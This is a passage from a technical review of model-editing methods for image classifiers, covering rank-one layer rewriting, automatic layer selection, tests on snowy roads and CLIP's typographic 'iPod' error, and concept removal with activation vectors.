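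Yang and colleagues argue that the edit harms a network when the new key has a part $r$ at right angles to every key in $C$, as might happen if none of the ordinary pictures contained snow. Their proof does not support this. An update along $r$ has no effect on the keys in $C$, because they are all at right angles to $r$. In the example, the shift of the bare road disappears as the second entry of $C$ moves toward 0. The danger is instead to inputs missing from $C$, because the calculation does not account for them.

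### From one doctored photo to new weights

In a generator, the user has to supply the new value, for example by pasting a tree over a dome. A classifier can produce the new value itself if it already handles an unaltered version of the picture well. Santurkar and colleagues used this approach to teach VGG16 to treat snowy roads as roads.

1. They chose an ImageNet photo $x$ of a police van and marked the pixels of the road. The marked region is the mask.
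2. They made a copy $x'$ in which a snow texture from Flickr replaced the road. The van stayed the same. The pair $(x, x')$ is the exemplar.
3. They ran $x'$ through the network up to the chosen layer $L$ and recorded the activations that enter $L$. These are the keys $k^*_{ij}$, one for each position $(i,j)$, and they represent snowy road.
4. They ran $x$ through the network and recorded the activations that leave $L$ at the same positions. These are the values $v^*_{ij}$, and they represent ordinary road.
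5. They looked for new weights of $L$ that turn the keys into the values:

$$\min_\Lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \big\| v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij};\,W')\big\| \quad\text{with}\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

Here $f$ is the computation of layer $L$, and $S$ is the set of positions that the mask covers when shrunk to the layer's grid. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the grid is 14 by 14, so each position corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square. A road that fills the lower third of the photo supplies about 65 keys. If the user has several exemplars, $S$ includes the positions from all of them.

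Sometimes researchers start with the altered picture $x'$ and make the clean picture $x$ from it. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, labels various household objects "iPod" when someone sticks a note with that word on them. Santurkar and colleagues used a photo of a teapot with such a note as $x'$, and covered the writing with a white patch to make $x$. The edit then maps the text "iPod" to a blank area. In another version, they pasted the typed word onto an ImageNet photo of a can opener. Yang and colleagues also made clean pictures from altered ones, using medical photos in which coloured patches often appear beside harmless skin lesions. They covered the patches with skin from another part of the photo.

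The calculation compares the activations that leave $L$ with the ones that should leave it. It doesn't use the later layers, the head or the label "police van", so mislabelling the photo "ambulance" would not change the edit.

Because the edit is calculated without labels, it could help with other vehicles, but the calculation can still pick up information about the class. In a late layer, the activations at each position depend on a large part of the picture, so the keys and values for the road may partly describe the van. Tests on other classes are needed to measure how much this matters.

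### Fitting the weights in a real network

In a real layer, $f$ includes batch normalisation and ReLU as well as matrix multiplication. Santurkar and colleagues change only the convolution's weights. Because of the ReLU, the formula for $\Lambda$ is no longer exact. For example, if the target value is 0, any negative number before the ReLU gives the same output. The row $C^{-1}d$ can stay the same because it concerns only the convolution's input side, and the software searches for $\Lambda$ step by step.

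The search uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each number separately. The last convolution in VGG16 has about 2.4 million weights (512 filters of 3 by 3 over 512 input features), but a rank-one change leaves only the 512 × 9 = 4,608 entries of $\Lambda$ to find. For the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues ran 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.0001. Their edits take a little more than a minute each, because they run only a section of the network on a handful of pictures. Computing $C$ takes a pass over many more pictures, but other edits to the same layer can reuse the result.

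One can also train all the layer's weights and regularly remove any part of the change that does not lie along the allowed row, as Bau and colleagues did every 10 steps. When they turned domes into trees, this method changed fewer dome pixels than searching for $\Lambda$ directly (48.65% against 59.43%), but it altered the rest of the picture only about a quarter as much.

ResNets need one more precaution because a skip connection adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. If an edit makes a layer inside a block respond to a snowy road as it would to an ordinary road, the skip connection still adds the snow from the block's original input, which can weaken or cancel the edit. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last layer in a block and count the sum after the skip connection as that layer's output. The search then has to find weights that give the right sum,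 so the edited layer learns to compensate for the snow from the skip connection.

### What the user supplies and decides

The user has to name the concept, choose what should replace it, and make at least one exemplar. Kim and Do, who edit whole classes instead, object that earlier methods often need object masks and separate work on each image. Santurkar and colleagues, however, got better results without a mask, by requiring the right output at every position in the picture, and they used this version for both the snow edit and the iPod edit. They suspect that including the positions outside the road helps preserve the rest of the layer's behaviour. Leaving out the mask saves less work than it seems to, because the user still has to find the road to cover it with snow.

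A more serious limitation is that the user must already know what is causing the errors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* that the user needs to know the new concept, where it is in the picture, and which concept should replace it. Someone who notices only that the classifier gets many buses wrong can fine-tune it on photos of buses, but cannot make an exemplar until she finds out that snow is the cause.

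The user also has to decide whether the two concepts should count as the same. In their larger tests, Santurkar and colleagues left out cases in which the altered concept was essential to the class. For example, if an edit makes a network classify a furry-textured dog as a terrier, nobody should expect it to get better at recognising poodles. The calculation does not detect when the user has wrongly equated two concepts, and it will fit a harmful exemplar as readily as a useful one. Santurkar and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same method to plant a weakness in a classifier.

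An edit also requires choosing the layer, the number of steps and the step size. Santurkar and colleagues chose these settings by measuring accuracy on altered pictures with known classes, using a different set of pictures for each concept. They had too few photos to do this for the snow and iPod edits, so they reused settings that had worked well in the larger tests, including editing the last convolutional layer. The edit itself needs no labels, but the owner of an unfamiliar network would need some to know which layer to edit.

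### Choosing the layer automatically

Editing the last convolutional layer is the usual choice, because late layers represent whole objects and scenes. Yang and colleagues edited the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time and found that the best layer to edit depended on the dataset and the type of error. They then developed a way to find that layer from a single pair of clean and altered pictures.

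Their software gradually blends the altered picture into the clean one and calculates how much each activation contributes to the change in the network's prediction. These contributions add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. A rank-one edit can act only along $C^{-1}k^*$, so the software keeps only the part of the contributions that lies in that direction and edits the layer where this part is largest. It then repeats the measurement and may pick another layer. The procedure uses no masks and stops when the network's predictions for the two pictures are close enough, or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit.

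To check the software's choice of layer, Yang and colleagues edited every candidate layer separately and ranked the results. The software had picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks, and one of two networks of another convolutional type, EfficientNet-B4. The samples are small, but these results are much better than guessing among 8, 16 and 12 layers, respectively.

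Choosing the layer this way made the edits more effective. Yang and colleagues blended a logo into 0.1% of the ImageNet training pictures and gave those pictures the same wrong label. The trained network then assigned that class to 87.24% of the test pictures with the logo. An edit to the last convolutional layer, based on one cleaned picture, reduced this to 3.01%, and an edit with automatic layer choice reduced it to 1.61%. With a different logo, the figures after the two edits were 15.24% and 6.15%. Overall accuracy with automatic choice was about one percentage point lower for the first logo and 0.7 points higher for the second.

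An artificial logo is an easy test because it looks the same in every picture and the clean original is available. A harder test is the Waterbirds dataset, where most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Using ten cleaned pictures, an edit to the last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.90% to 66.84%, and an edit to an automatically chosen layer raised it to 69.18%. The background therefore still caused many errors after either edit. The stopping rule depends on overall accuracy, so this method needs labelled pictures too.

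### Language models and vision transformers

Researchers soon applied the memory view to transformers that process text. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network with two weight matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats the output of the first matrix as a key and the second matrix as the memory that returns a value. It changes single facts in a language model with the rank-one update of Bau and colleagues. *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* (2022) corrects translation errors using one example in which the model mistranslates a word and one in which it translates the word correctly. The edit maps the bad representation of the word to the good one, much as an exemplar maps snowy road to road.

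For vision transformers, researchers have so far used parts of the method for other purposes. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) makes a rank-one change to the second matrix of the small network in one layer of CLIP's vision transformer. The change $\Delta W$ has the smallest weights that satisfy $\Delta W\,t = y$ for a chosen input direction $t$ and output $y$. This is the $C = I$ case from the worked example, so the change doesn't depend on which inputs are common. It is meant to defend CLIP against pictures that an attacker has subtly altered, and it does not repair how the model uses a concept.

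*X-Edit* (2026) corrects the mistakes of vision transformers on medical images. The user supplies pictures that the network got wrong and anchor pictures whose representations should stay the same. The method allows changes only in the null space, the directions in which the anchors have no activity. In the worked example, with the bare road as the only anchor, this would permit the crude edit, which leaves the bare road unchanged but deletes white texture from every other picture. How well such an edit works depends on whether the anchors include everything worth protecting.

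*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* automates the choice of which weights to edit. In an initial test, it fine-tuned different groups of three consecutive layers on 100 photos of volleyball that a transformer had labelled "basketball". Changing the attention steps tended to disturb unrelated pictures, whereas changing the small networks in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between fixing the errors and leaving other pictures unaffected. The method then trains a second network to choose, for each misclassified picture, which rows and columns of those small networks' weight matrices to change. The method needs no mask or replacement concept, but it corrects the error by ordinary fine-tuning on the right label, so it is an output edit.

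*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the iPod edit. Its method finds the parts of CLIP's attention that carry information about written text and suppresses them while the network runs, without rewriting weights. None of these four methods uses an exemplar to teach a vision transformer to treat one concept as another.

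This kind of edit is probably harder in a transformer than in a convolutional network. Every step in a transformer adds to the existing vectors, so each layer has the same problem as the inside of a ResNet block. The ResNet remedy, counting the sum as the layer's output, should also work here. Attention is a bigger obstacle because once it has copied information about the snow to other patches, the keys at the road's positions cover only part of the network's information about the snow.

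## Whether an edit reaches classes it was not made on

An edit calculated from one photo of a police van is worth making only if it also helps the classifier recognise other things on snowy roads. Otherwise, the owner might as well collect labelled photos. Santurkar and colleagues tested the reach of their edits on real photos of snowy roads, on household objects with a note stuck to them, and on a large set of restyled pictures. In each test, they compared the edit with local and global fine-tuning on the same altered pictures, labelled with the right class.

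### Snowy roads

For the first test, they chose seven ImageNet classes that often appear with roads: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and motor scooter. They searched Flickr for each class name followed by "on snow" and kept the pictures that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. This gave them about 20 pictures per class, except for traffic lights, which had only nine.

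The police van is not one of the seven classes, so every test picture belongs to a class the edit was not made on. The snow in the exemplar was a texture pasted over the road, not real snow. After the edit, VGG16 made fewer mistakes on the real photos, consistently across several classes. Neither local nor global fine-tuning on the same picture improved accuracy.

The edit helped the network recognise fire trucks and school buses, which it would not have done if it had just pushed snowy scenes toward "police van". The later layers therefore probably used the replaced activations much as they use those of an ordinary road. The test is too small to show much more. With 20 pictures in a class, one picture changes the class's accuracy by five percentage points, so differences between the seven classes could easily be due to chance.

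Santurkar and colleagues checked for side effects on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correct pictures to 224. This small drop is reassuring, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with an edit that causes new errors on up to about 3.5% of snowy pictures.

### A note reading "iPod"

The second test used a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone. Santurkar and colleagues photographed a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle against a plain background. They photographed each object again with a blank piece of paper attached, and a third time with "iPod" handwritten on the paper. CLIP labelled all six objects correctly when the paper was blank and labelled all six "iPod" when it had the word on it, so the word, rather than the paper, caused the mistake.

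The edit made from the teapot with its note and the one made from the can opener with the typed word both corrected all six mistakes. The can opener edit is better evidence because it was made without any of the test objects or any handwriting.

Local fine-tuning with the label "teapot" corrected three of the six pictures. Global fine-tuning corrected five, but it also made CLIP classify the vase with the note on it as a teapot. It considerably lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods and worked only with particular training settings.

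One training step can cause both side effects, as a small example shows. Suppose a head has the features (teapot, vase, iPod), where the third responds to both the device and the written word, and all constants are zero. The rows are (3, 0, 0) for "teapot", (0, 3, 0) for "vase" and (0, 0, 2) for "iPod". A teapot with the note has features (1, 0, 2), so "iPod" scores 4 and "teapot" scores 3. One training step on this picture with the label "teapot" and a step size of 1.5 changes the rows to about (4.10, 0, 2.20) for "teapot", (−0.02, 3, −0.04) for "vase" and (−1.08, 0, −0.16) for "iPod".

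| Picture | Features | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot with note | (1, 0, 2) | iPod (4 to 3) | teapot (8.5 to −0.1) |
| Vase with note | (0, 1, 2) | iPod (4 to 3) | teapot (4.4 to 2.9) |
| Ordinary iPod | (0, 0, 2) | iPod (4 to 0) | teapot (4.4 to −0.1) |

Training raised the "teapot" row's weights on every feature active in the picture, and the word's features were more active than the teapot's. The edit avoids tying the word to "teapot" by mapping the word's features to those of a blank area, which favour no class.

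It also left accuracy on ordinary iPod pictures largely intact. That would be surprising if the edited layer represented the word and the device by the same direction, as the toy head does, so CLIP probably still keeps them apart at that layer. The test covers only one word, though, and six objects on plain backgrounds. Whether an edit made for "iPod" would also stop CLIP from reading "pizza" is a separate question. (Kim and Do returned to the snow and typographic tests in 2025 with edits aimed at whole classes.)

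### Restyled pictures from ImageNet and Places

Real photos of altered concepts are hard to collect, so Santurkar and colleagues also built an automatic test. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel by the object or material it shows, finds a concept such as "grass" or "wheel" in existing pictures. A second network then repaints only those pixels in a chosen style, such as snow, wood or graffiti. The researchers used two segmentation networks, one trained on the COCO dataset to recognise 182 concepts and one trained on the LVIS dataset to recognise 1,230.

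The classifiers were VGG16 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and VGG16 and ResNet-18 for Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. Each test paired one concept with one of eight styles and ran as follows:

1. They picked a target class at random and took a few exemplars from it, usually three or ten.
2. They used the exemplars to edit the classifier or to fine-tune it.
3. They counted mistakes on other restyled pictures, separately for the target class and for all other classes that contain the concept.
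4. They repeated the count with textures that the exemplars had not used, for example a different kind of wood.

The score is the share of errors corrected, as defined at the start.

With three exemplars, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors in non-target classes. The gains extended to unfamiliar textures. Fine-tuning also corrected errors in the target class, but in the other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. Fine-tuning on more exemplars, or allowing a larger loss of overall accuracy, often worsened performance on those classes.

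A score of 20% is modest. If snow on the road makes a network misclassify 15 of 100 pictures, an edit that scores 20% corrects only three of those errors. The results also depended on the network. For ResNet-50, scores in non-target classes with unfamiliar textures stayed below 15% for the COCO concepts and below 20% for the LVIS concepts, even with ten exemplars.

The score is a net figure, so it also doesn't show new mistakes separately. When Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG16 to treat snow like grass, the edit corrected 32.89% of the pictures in their breakdown and introduced errors in 7.24%, including a unicycle that the edited model mislabeled as a mountain bike. Fine-tuning corrected 3.12% and introduced errors in 11.25%.

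More recent work tends to report the two numbers separately. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, gives a "fix rate" for answers that were wrong before the edit and a "flip rate" for answers that were right. It tests systems that answer questions about medical scans, but the same scores could apply to image classifiers. The flip rate would matter more to an owner who must not lose any class that currently works.

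The choice of test cases also favours editing. Santurkar and colleagues tested a concept only if it appeared in at least 20% of the test pictures of three or more classes, and if restyling it lowered accuracy on those pictures by at least 15%. They needed this filter to see any difference between the methods, but it guarantees that several classes share the concept and that the concept causes the errors, which are two of the three premises behind feature editing. The test therefore measures how well an edit works when those premises hold, but not how often they hold for a real classifier's errors.

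Each result also depended on more data than the exemplars. Santurkar and colleagues chose the settings using 30% of the remaining restyled pictures, which were labelled and came from other classes as well as the target class. An owner with only three exemplars would not have these extra pictures.

### Layer, exemplars, mask and rank

Santurkar and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered.

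Different layers of VGG16 were edited with ten exemplars, using the snow and graffiti styles. Edits to later layers corrected more errors, both in the target class and in other classes. Local fine-tuning also did better on the target class in later layers, with its best result in the second-to-last layer, but it did worse on other classes the later the layer. Editing a late layer probably makes it easier to replace "snowy road" as a unit, but also easier to tie snow to one class.

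Yang and colleagues found that, for some errors, editing an earlier layer worked better than editing the last one. Those errors came largely from small artificial patterns, which earlier layers may represent more cleanly than a snowy road.

**Number of exemplars.** Adding exemplars improved editing on both target and non-target classes, but improved fine-tuning only on the target class, and less steadily. Each new exemplar provides another example of snowy road for the edit, but fine-tuning on it also pushes the model further toward predicting "police van". VGG16's overall accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of its original 73.70% regardless of the number of exemplars.

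**Mask.** Editing worked better without a mask, as the previous section reported.

When the researchers let the edit change the layer's weights freely, it corrected fewer errors in both groups of classes than a rank-one edit did. They suggest that the weights overfit, adapting to accidental details of the few exemplars. This is plausible because the last convolution of VGG16 has 512 times as many weights as a rank-one edit adjusts.

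### How fair the comparison with fine-tuning is

Given the result on rank, part of editing's advantage over fine-tuning may come from the rank restriction rather than from editing features. Fine-tuning, like the weakened edit, changes the layer's weights without that restriction.

The editor also uses more information than fine-tuning, including the original picture as well as the altered one. Without a mask, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has to match 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers for each exemplar, whereas fine-tuning uses one label. The table $C$ adds information about all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures, and fine-tuning uses nothing comparable.

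Fine-tuning has especially little to correct when the network already predicts the label. In the edit that treats snow like grass, the exemplars were photos of English springers, a breed of dog. Santurkar and colleagues show five of these photos with snow in place of the grass, and VGG16 labelled four of them correctly. Editing can still use such photos, because snow changes the layer's activations even when the predicted class stays the same.

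Working with pairs has this advantage even without a feature edit. One could fine-tune the network until it gives the altered picture the same 1,000 class probabilities as the original, which needs no label and specifies outputs instead of activations. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* uses a loss of this kind to train its second network, which chooses the weights to edit. Santurkar and colleagues did not include such fine-tuning among their baselines.

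The edits they compared differ in whether the target is a set of activations or a label, and in whether the weight change has rank one. They tested three of the four combinations.

| | Rank-one change | Unrestricted change to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Target: activations of the original picture** | Editing: corrects errors in the target class and in other classes | Editing without the restriction: corrects fewer errors in both |
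| **Target: class label** | Not tested | Local fine-tuning: corrects errors in the target class, usually adds errors in other classes |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because neither method there has the rank restriction or uses $C$. On the two ImageNet networks, editing without the restriction never scored below −5% in non-target classes, while fine-tuning scores fell to between about −5% and −20%, depending on the concepts and textures. So the activation target seems to protect other classes by itself, although the two methods were also trained differently. Fine-tuning ran for 500 to 800 steps of ordinary gradient descent, and editing ran for at least 10,000 steps of Adam. Santurkar and colleagues report that longer fine-tuning would not have helped, because the best settings lay inside the range they tried.

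The missing combination is a rank-one change trained on a label. The formula for the edit gives some reason to expect this to work poorly. The rank-one restriction fixes the row $(C^{-1}d)^\top$, so the change would still act on snowy roads in general. But training would choose the column $\Lambda$ to make "police van" more likely, so every snowy road would be pushed toward that label, including the one under a school bus.

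However, if snow hides evidence that all vehicles share, such as wheels, then restoring that evidence is one way to make "police van" more likely, and it would help the bus too. With so few numbers to adjust, training might be limited to this shared repair. An experiment is needed to find out which effect is larger. It would be easy to run, since Santurkar and colleagues published their code and each of their edits takes about a minute.

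### Low-rank edits and unfamiliar pictures

*Edit at your own risk* (2023) came closest to separating the two explanations. It tested a simpler low-rank edit that, like the full rewriting method, targets the activations of the original picture, and the simpler edit did about as well. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from the rank restriction, and less from exactly how it calculates the row. But because the simpler edit still had a feature target, the experiment does not show how well a low-rank edit driven by labels would work. It also does not show how far such edits transfer to classes outside the exemplars.

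It mainly studied how edits affect a network's robustness, meaning its accuracy on pictures that differ from the training data, such as blurred photos or drawings. Edits tended to reduce robustness, and how much depended on the method and the layer edited. Checking that ordinary accuracy falls by no more than 0.25% would not reveal this, because the ordinary test set contains few such pictures. For example, an edit for snowy roads could pass every check in the snow test and still make the network less accurate on pictures taken in fog.

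The remedy that *Edit at your own risk* proposes is to stop partway between the old weights and the new ones:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\,W', \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the two-feature layer from the previous section, the full edit changed the output for a snowy road from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and shifted the output for a bare road by 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the output for the snowy road is (1, 0.5) and the output for the bare road shifts by 0.1. Within one linear layer, halving the edit therefore halves both the repair and the damage. The trade-off can be better for predictions, because a picture's class changes only when one logit overtakes another. If half of the repair is enough to correct most buses, the owner avoids half of the shift and loses few corrections.

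### Editing a vision transformer from labels

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) provides some evidence about restricted edits that start from labels, because its method corrects one misclassified image by fine-tuning only selected weights in the backbone.

The test pictures are ones on which two vision transformers disagreed, the one to be edited and a stronger one with the same design. A search through Flickr found the pictures on which their predictions differed most, and two people checked the stronger network's predictions. This produced 2,354 photos in 16 groups, each covering one confusion, such as volleyballs that the weaker network labels "basketball". Two more groups contain AI-generated pictures, 860 in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 of objects under stage lighting.

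The researchers edited the network with one picture from each group, measured accuracy on the group's other pictures, and repeated this for every picture. They call the result generalisation. In the 16 groups of photos, it means, for example, that an edit made on one volleyball corrects other volleyballs. This is a much weaker requirement than in the snow test, where an edit made on a police van had to correct fire trucks. The two generated groups are closer to the snow test because their pictures are grouped by a style or a kind of lighting.

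The study tests for side effects more strictly than the snow test does. It uses 2,071 pictures on which the original network was nearly undecided, including sketches and other artistic renderings. Most ordinary test pictures are so far from the boundary between two classes that even a clumsy edit doesn't change how the network labels them.

Almost every method corrected the picture it was given, but few corrected similar pictures without disturbing unrelated ones. Two of the methods resemble the missing combination in the table:

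- **LoRA** fine-tunes a network but restricts each weight change to a low rank. Here it changed the attention steps in all layers. It left unrelated pictures mostly alone but generalised poorly.
- **ROME** is the rank-one method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied here to the last small network of the transformer. In language models, it first searches for the output value that makes the model give the desired answer, and then writes this value into the layer. With only a picture and a label to work from, it presumably did the same here. It generalised poorly as well.

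These results suggest that low rank alone does not make a label-driven edit reach further, but the evidence is indirect. Both methods changed a transformer rather than a convolutional network, and neither was tested on a concept shared by many classes. LoRA also changed the attention steps, which are a poor place for such edits.

The study also varied how many weights its own method could change, from 12.4% of the network down to 0.83%. Changing fewer weights caused fewer side effects but reduced generalisation, whereas Santurkar and colleagues found that their restriction improved it. The different targets may explain this. A tight restriction may remove accidental details and keep the replacement when the target is the network's own response to a bare road, but leave just enough freedom to correct the one picture when the target is a label.

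Choosing the weights to edit at random worked about as well as a standard penalty on large changes, and was clearly worse than the learned selection only when the edit could touch less than 1.65% of the weights. The learned selection picked largely the same weights for two pictures with the same confusion, with far less overlap when the confusions differed. Using two or three pictures from a group instead of one improved the results further.

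### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly measured other kinds of reach. Kim and Do deliberately change one class at a time, so they treat any effect on another class as a side effect. Ropinski and Kranz score their edits on new pictures of the same concept and on unrelated pictures, but the concept belongs to only one class.

The most relevant recent results come from Yang and colleagues' work on planted logos. When a classifier assigns every picture with a logo to the same wrong class, many classes share the error, so an edit made with one cleaned picture can show how far the correction reaches. After the rank-one edit to the last convolutional layer, made with one cleaned picture, the classifier still misclassified 3.01% of the ImageNet test pictures because of the logo, compared with 79.91% after fine-tuning on one cleaned picture and 21.86% after fine-tuning on 20. The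 edit reduced overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and one-picture fine-tuning reduced it by 3.1.

They then tested whether an edit carries over to other versions of the logo. They trained a network with the logo in five positions and edited it using one picture with the logo at the bottom right. Before the edit, the logo worked in more than 99% of cases at each position tested. Afterwards it worked in 6.36% of cases at the bottom right and in 8.95% to 9.47% at three other positions. In a similar test with four degrees of transparency, the edit reduced the rate from above 95% to below 8% at all four.

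An edit probably reaches other classes more easily with the logo than with snow. The training images showed the logo at every position and transparency, always with the same wrong label, so training favored similar representations for all versions. A convolutional network also applies the same filters at every position, so moving the logo is an easy test. Snow on roads varies much more, and a network trained on few examples of it may represent it differently in each scene. As in the earlier work, the comparison does not include a rank-one edit trained on labels.

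Yang and colleagues consider adaptation to new conditions the harder problem and argue that it needs many examples. They assume that with $m$ examples the average squared error in estimating the right key is at most $\delta/m$, where $\delta$ measures how much the new pictures vary. They conclude that an error below $\varepsilon^2$ requires at least $\delta/\varepsilon^2$ examples. But an upper limit on the error shows only that this many examples are enough; fewer may also work. In the snow test, one exemplar with artificial snow improved recognition of several classes in real snow, though some errors remained.

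## Removing or shifting a concept inside the network

Rewriting a layer requires an exemplar and a replacement concept. An owner who only wants the network to stop using snow can more simply estimate the direction that represents snow in some layer and change how far the activations lie along it while the network runs. This doesn't require training the network, but it depends entirely on having the right direction, and the usual way of estimating one is poorly suited to removal.

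### Estimating the direction

The standard tool is the concept activation vector, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights form a vector that points from the activations without the concept towards those with it. Because example pictures define the concept, the user can choose it after the network has been trained.

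The vector was originally meant for measuring how much a concept influences a class. The concept's score for a class is the share of pictures for which the class's logit rises when the activations move a little along the vector. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has little influence.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, object that the vector that separates the two sets best need not be the one along which the concept moves the activations. A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two features. Snow adds 1 to the first, and bright light adds the same amount to both:

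$$a = (\text{snow} + \text{light},\ \text{light}).$$

The first feature alone doesn't show whether there is snow, because a value of 2 may come from strong light or from snow in weaker light. Subtracting the second feature from the first leaves only the snow, so a good linear classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But adding snow to a scene moves the activations along (1, 0). If the owner removes the direction (1, −1), the contribution of snow changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The first feature keeps half of snow's contribution, and snow now raises the second feature as if there were more light.

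The classifier predicts the label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues turn this round and predict the activations from the label. With $t_i$ as the label of picture $i$ and $a_i$ as its activations, the two problems are

$$\text{separating vector: } \min_{h,b} \sum_i (t_i - h \cdot a_i - b)^2, \qquad \text{pattern vector: } \min_{h,b} \sum_i \|a_i - t_i h - b\|^2.$$

(The first usually also penalizes large weights.) When the label is yes or no, the pattern vector points along the difference between the two groups' average activations. This is the subtraction from the first section, and it is the better choice here. In the example it gives (1, 0), provided the snowy pictures are on average no brighter than the others.

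The separating vector also depends on the scale of the features. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to separate the groups, so the vector can give little weight to the features that the concept changes most. Rescaling the features first reduces this problem, but people often skip it.

Pahde and colleagues measured how far off the vectors are by inserting concepts into pictures and recording how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on three datasets, the pattern vector was closer to the actual change, but the separating vector was better at telling the pictures apart. For ResNet-18, *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) reports cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For a green box placed in computer-drawn scenes of birds, the pattern vector scored 0.56 and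 the separating vector 0.04. For light reflections on photos of skin lesions, the scores were 0.47 and 0.33.

Those vectors came from ordinary pictures in each dataset. With artificial pairs that differ only in the concept, the pattern vector reached 0.82 and 0.62. This second comparison is less informative than it looks, because the pattern vector is the average of many pair differences and was very unlikely to score badly when compared with them.

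A better estimate of the direction should also give a better correction. Pahde and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning with an extra penalty whenever the output depended on the estimated direction. In ISIC2019, a collection of skin photos for cancer detection, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma training pictures. With the timestamp on every test photo, the uncorrected ResNet-18 was right 54% of the time. Correction with the best separating vector raised this to 60%, and correction with the pattern vector raised it to 73%. However, the pattern vector also lowered accuracy more on photos without a timestamp, from 84% to 76%.

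The result did not hold everywhere. On hand X-rays where extra brightness revealed the age group, one of the separating vectors did better on ResNet-18 (74% against 67%). For real band-aids in the skin photos, no vector changed ResNet-18's accuracy, but band-aids had caused it few errors before the edit. Pahde and colleagues still recommend the separating vector for detecting a concept, which is a different task from removing it.

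### Moving activations to a reference value

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, remove the concept by projection. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) Their method, Projective Class Artifact Compensation or P-ClArC, is the one that did so badly in Yang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Let $v$ be the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $z$ be the average activations of pictures without the concept. The method replaces the activations $a$ with

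$$h(a) = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\, v.$$

The edit moves every picture's activation to the same position along $v$, the average position of pictures without the concept, and leaves the components at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Setting the position to zero instead could produce activations unlike any that the later layers received during training.

For example, a layer might have two features, "snow" and "white paint". White surfaces activate both, so snow raises the first by 4 and the second by 3, which gives $v$ = (0.8, 0.6). The reference is $z$ = (1, 1). A bus in snow has activations (5, 4), which differ from the reference by (4, 3). The dot product of this difference with $v$ is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, and subtracting $5v$ from the activations gives (1, 1), the same as for a bus on a bare road. The last column of the table shows a cruder correction, which subtracts the average effect of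 snow, (4, 3), from every picture's activations.

| Picture | Activations | After projection | After subtracting (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus on bare road | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−3, −2) |
| Bus in snow | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Bus in light snow | (3, 2.5) | (1, 1) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Ambulance on bare road | (1, 6) | (−1.4, 4.2) | (−3, 3) |
| Ambulance in snow | (5, 9) | (−1.4, 4.2) | (1, 6) |

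Projection works perfectly on the buses, however much snow there is. It damages the ambulance, which has no snow but lies far along $v$ because it has a lot of white paint. If the network needs a paint value of 5 to recognise an ambulance, it now fails on both ambulances.

Anders and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all other concepts lie at right angles to $v$, so that pictures without the concept hardly vary along it. They call this assumption strong. They tested projection in VGG16 on ImageNet classes including "stole", a kind of shawl that training photos often show on mannequins, so that the mannequin's head had become a cue for the class. Projection did little harm on ordinary pictures from 100 classes, changing the average scores by at most 0.03 on a scale where the largest logit in each picture is 1.

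They then added the mannequin direction to every picture's activations in a middle layer. The average score of the right class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and projection brought it back to 0.87. This recovery was almost inevitable, because projection removes whatever lies along $v$, including what they had just added. They acknowledge that it also doesn't show whether the vector represents mannequin heads.

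To check that, they used heat maps showing which pixels mattered to the network. Some "stole" pictures have rounded corners, and the projection was meant to remove that cue. But all those pictures show the same person in the same blue stole, so comparing examples could not separate the corners from the stole. In a late layer, the projection had the opposite effect, making the network rely less on the stole and more on the corners. It worked as intended in an earlier layer. Early layers generally suited simple visual cues, and late layers complex ones such as mannequin heads.

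Anders and colleagues also describe a variant that involves training. It adds the concept's direction to the activations of randomly chosen pictures from all classes while the later layers continue to learn from the usual labels. The concept then no longer indicates one particular class, and the weights can adapt, which projection does not allow. On ordinary test pictures, the resulting network was as accurate as one fine-tuned without the added direction, and it was much more accurate when the direction was present in every test picture. This requires ten further passes through the training data for each concept.

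### Correcting only some pictures

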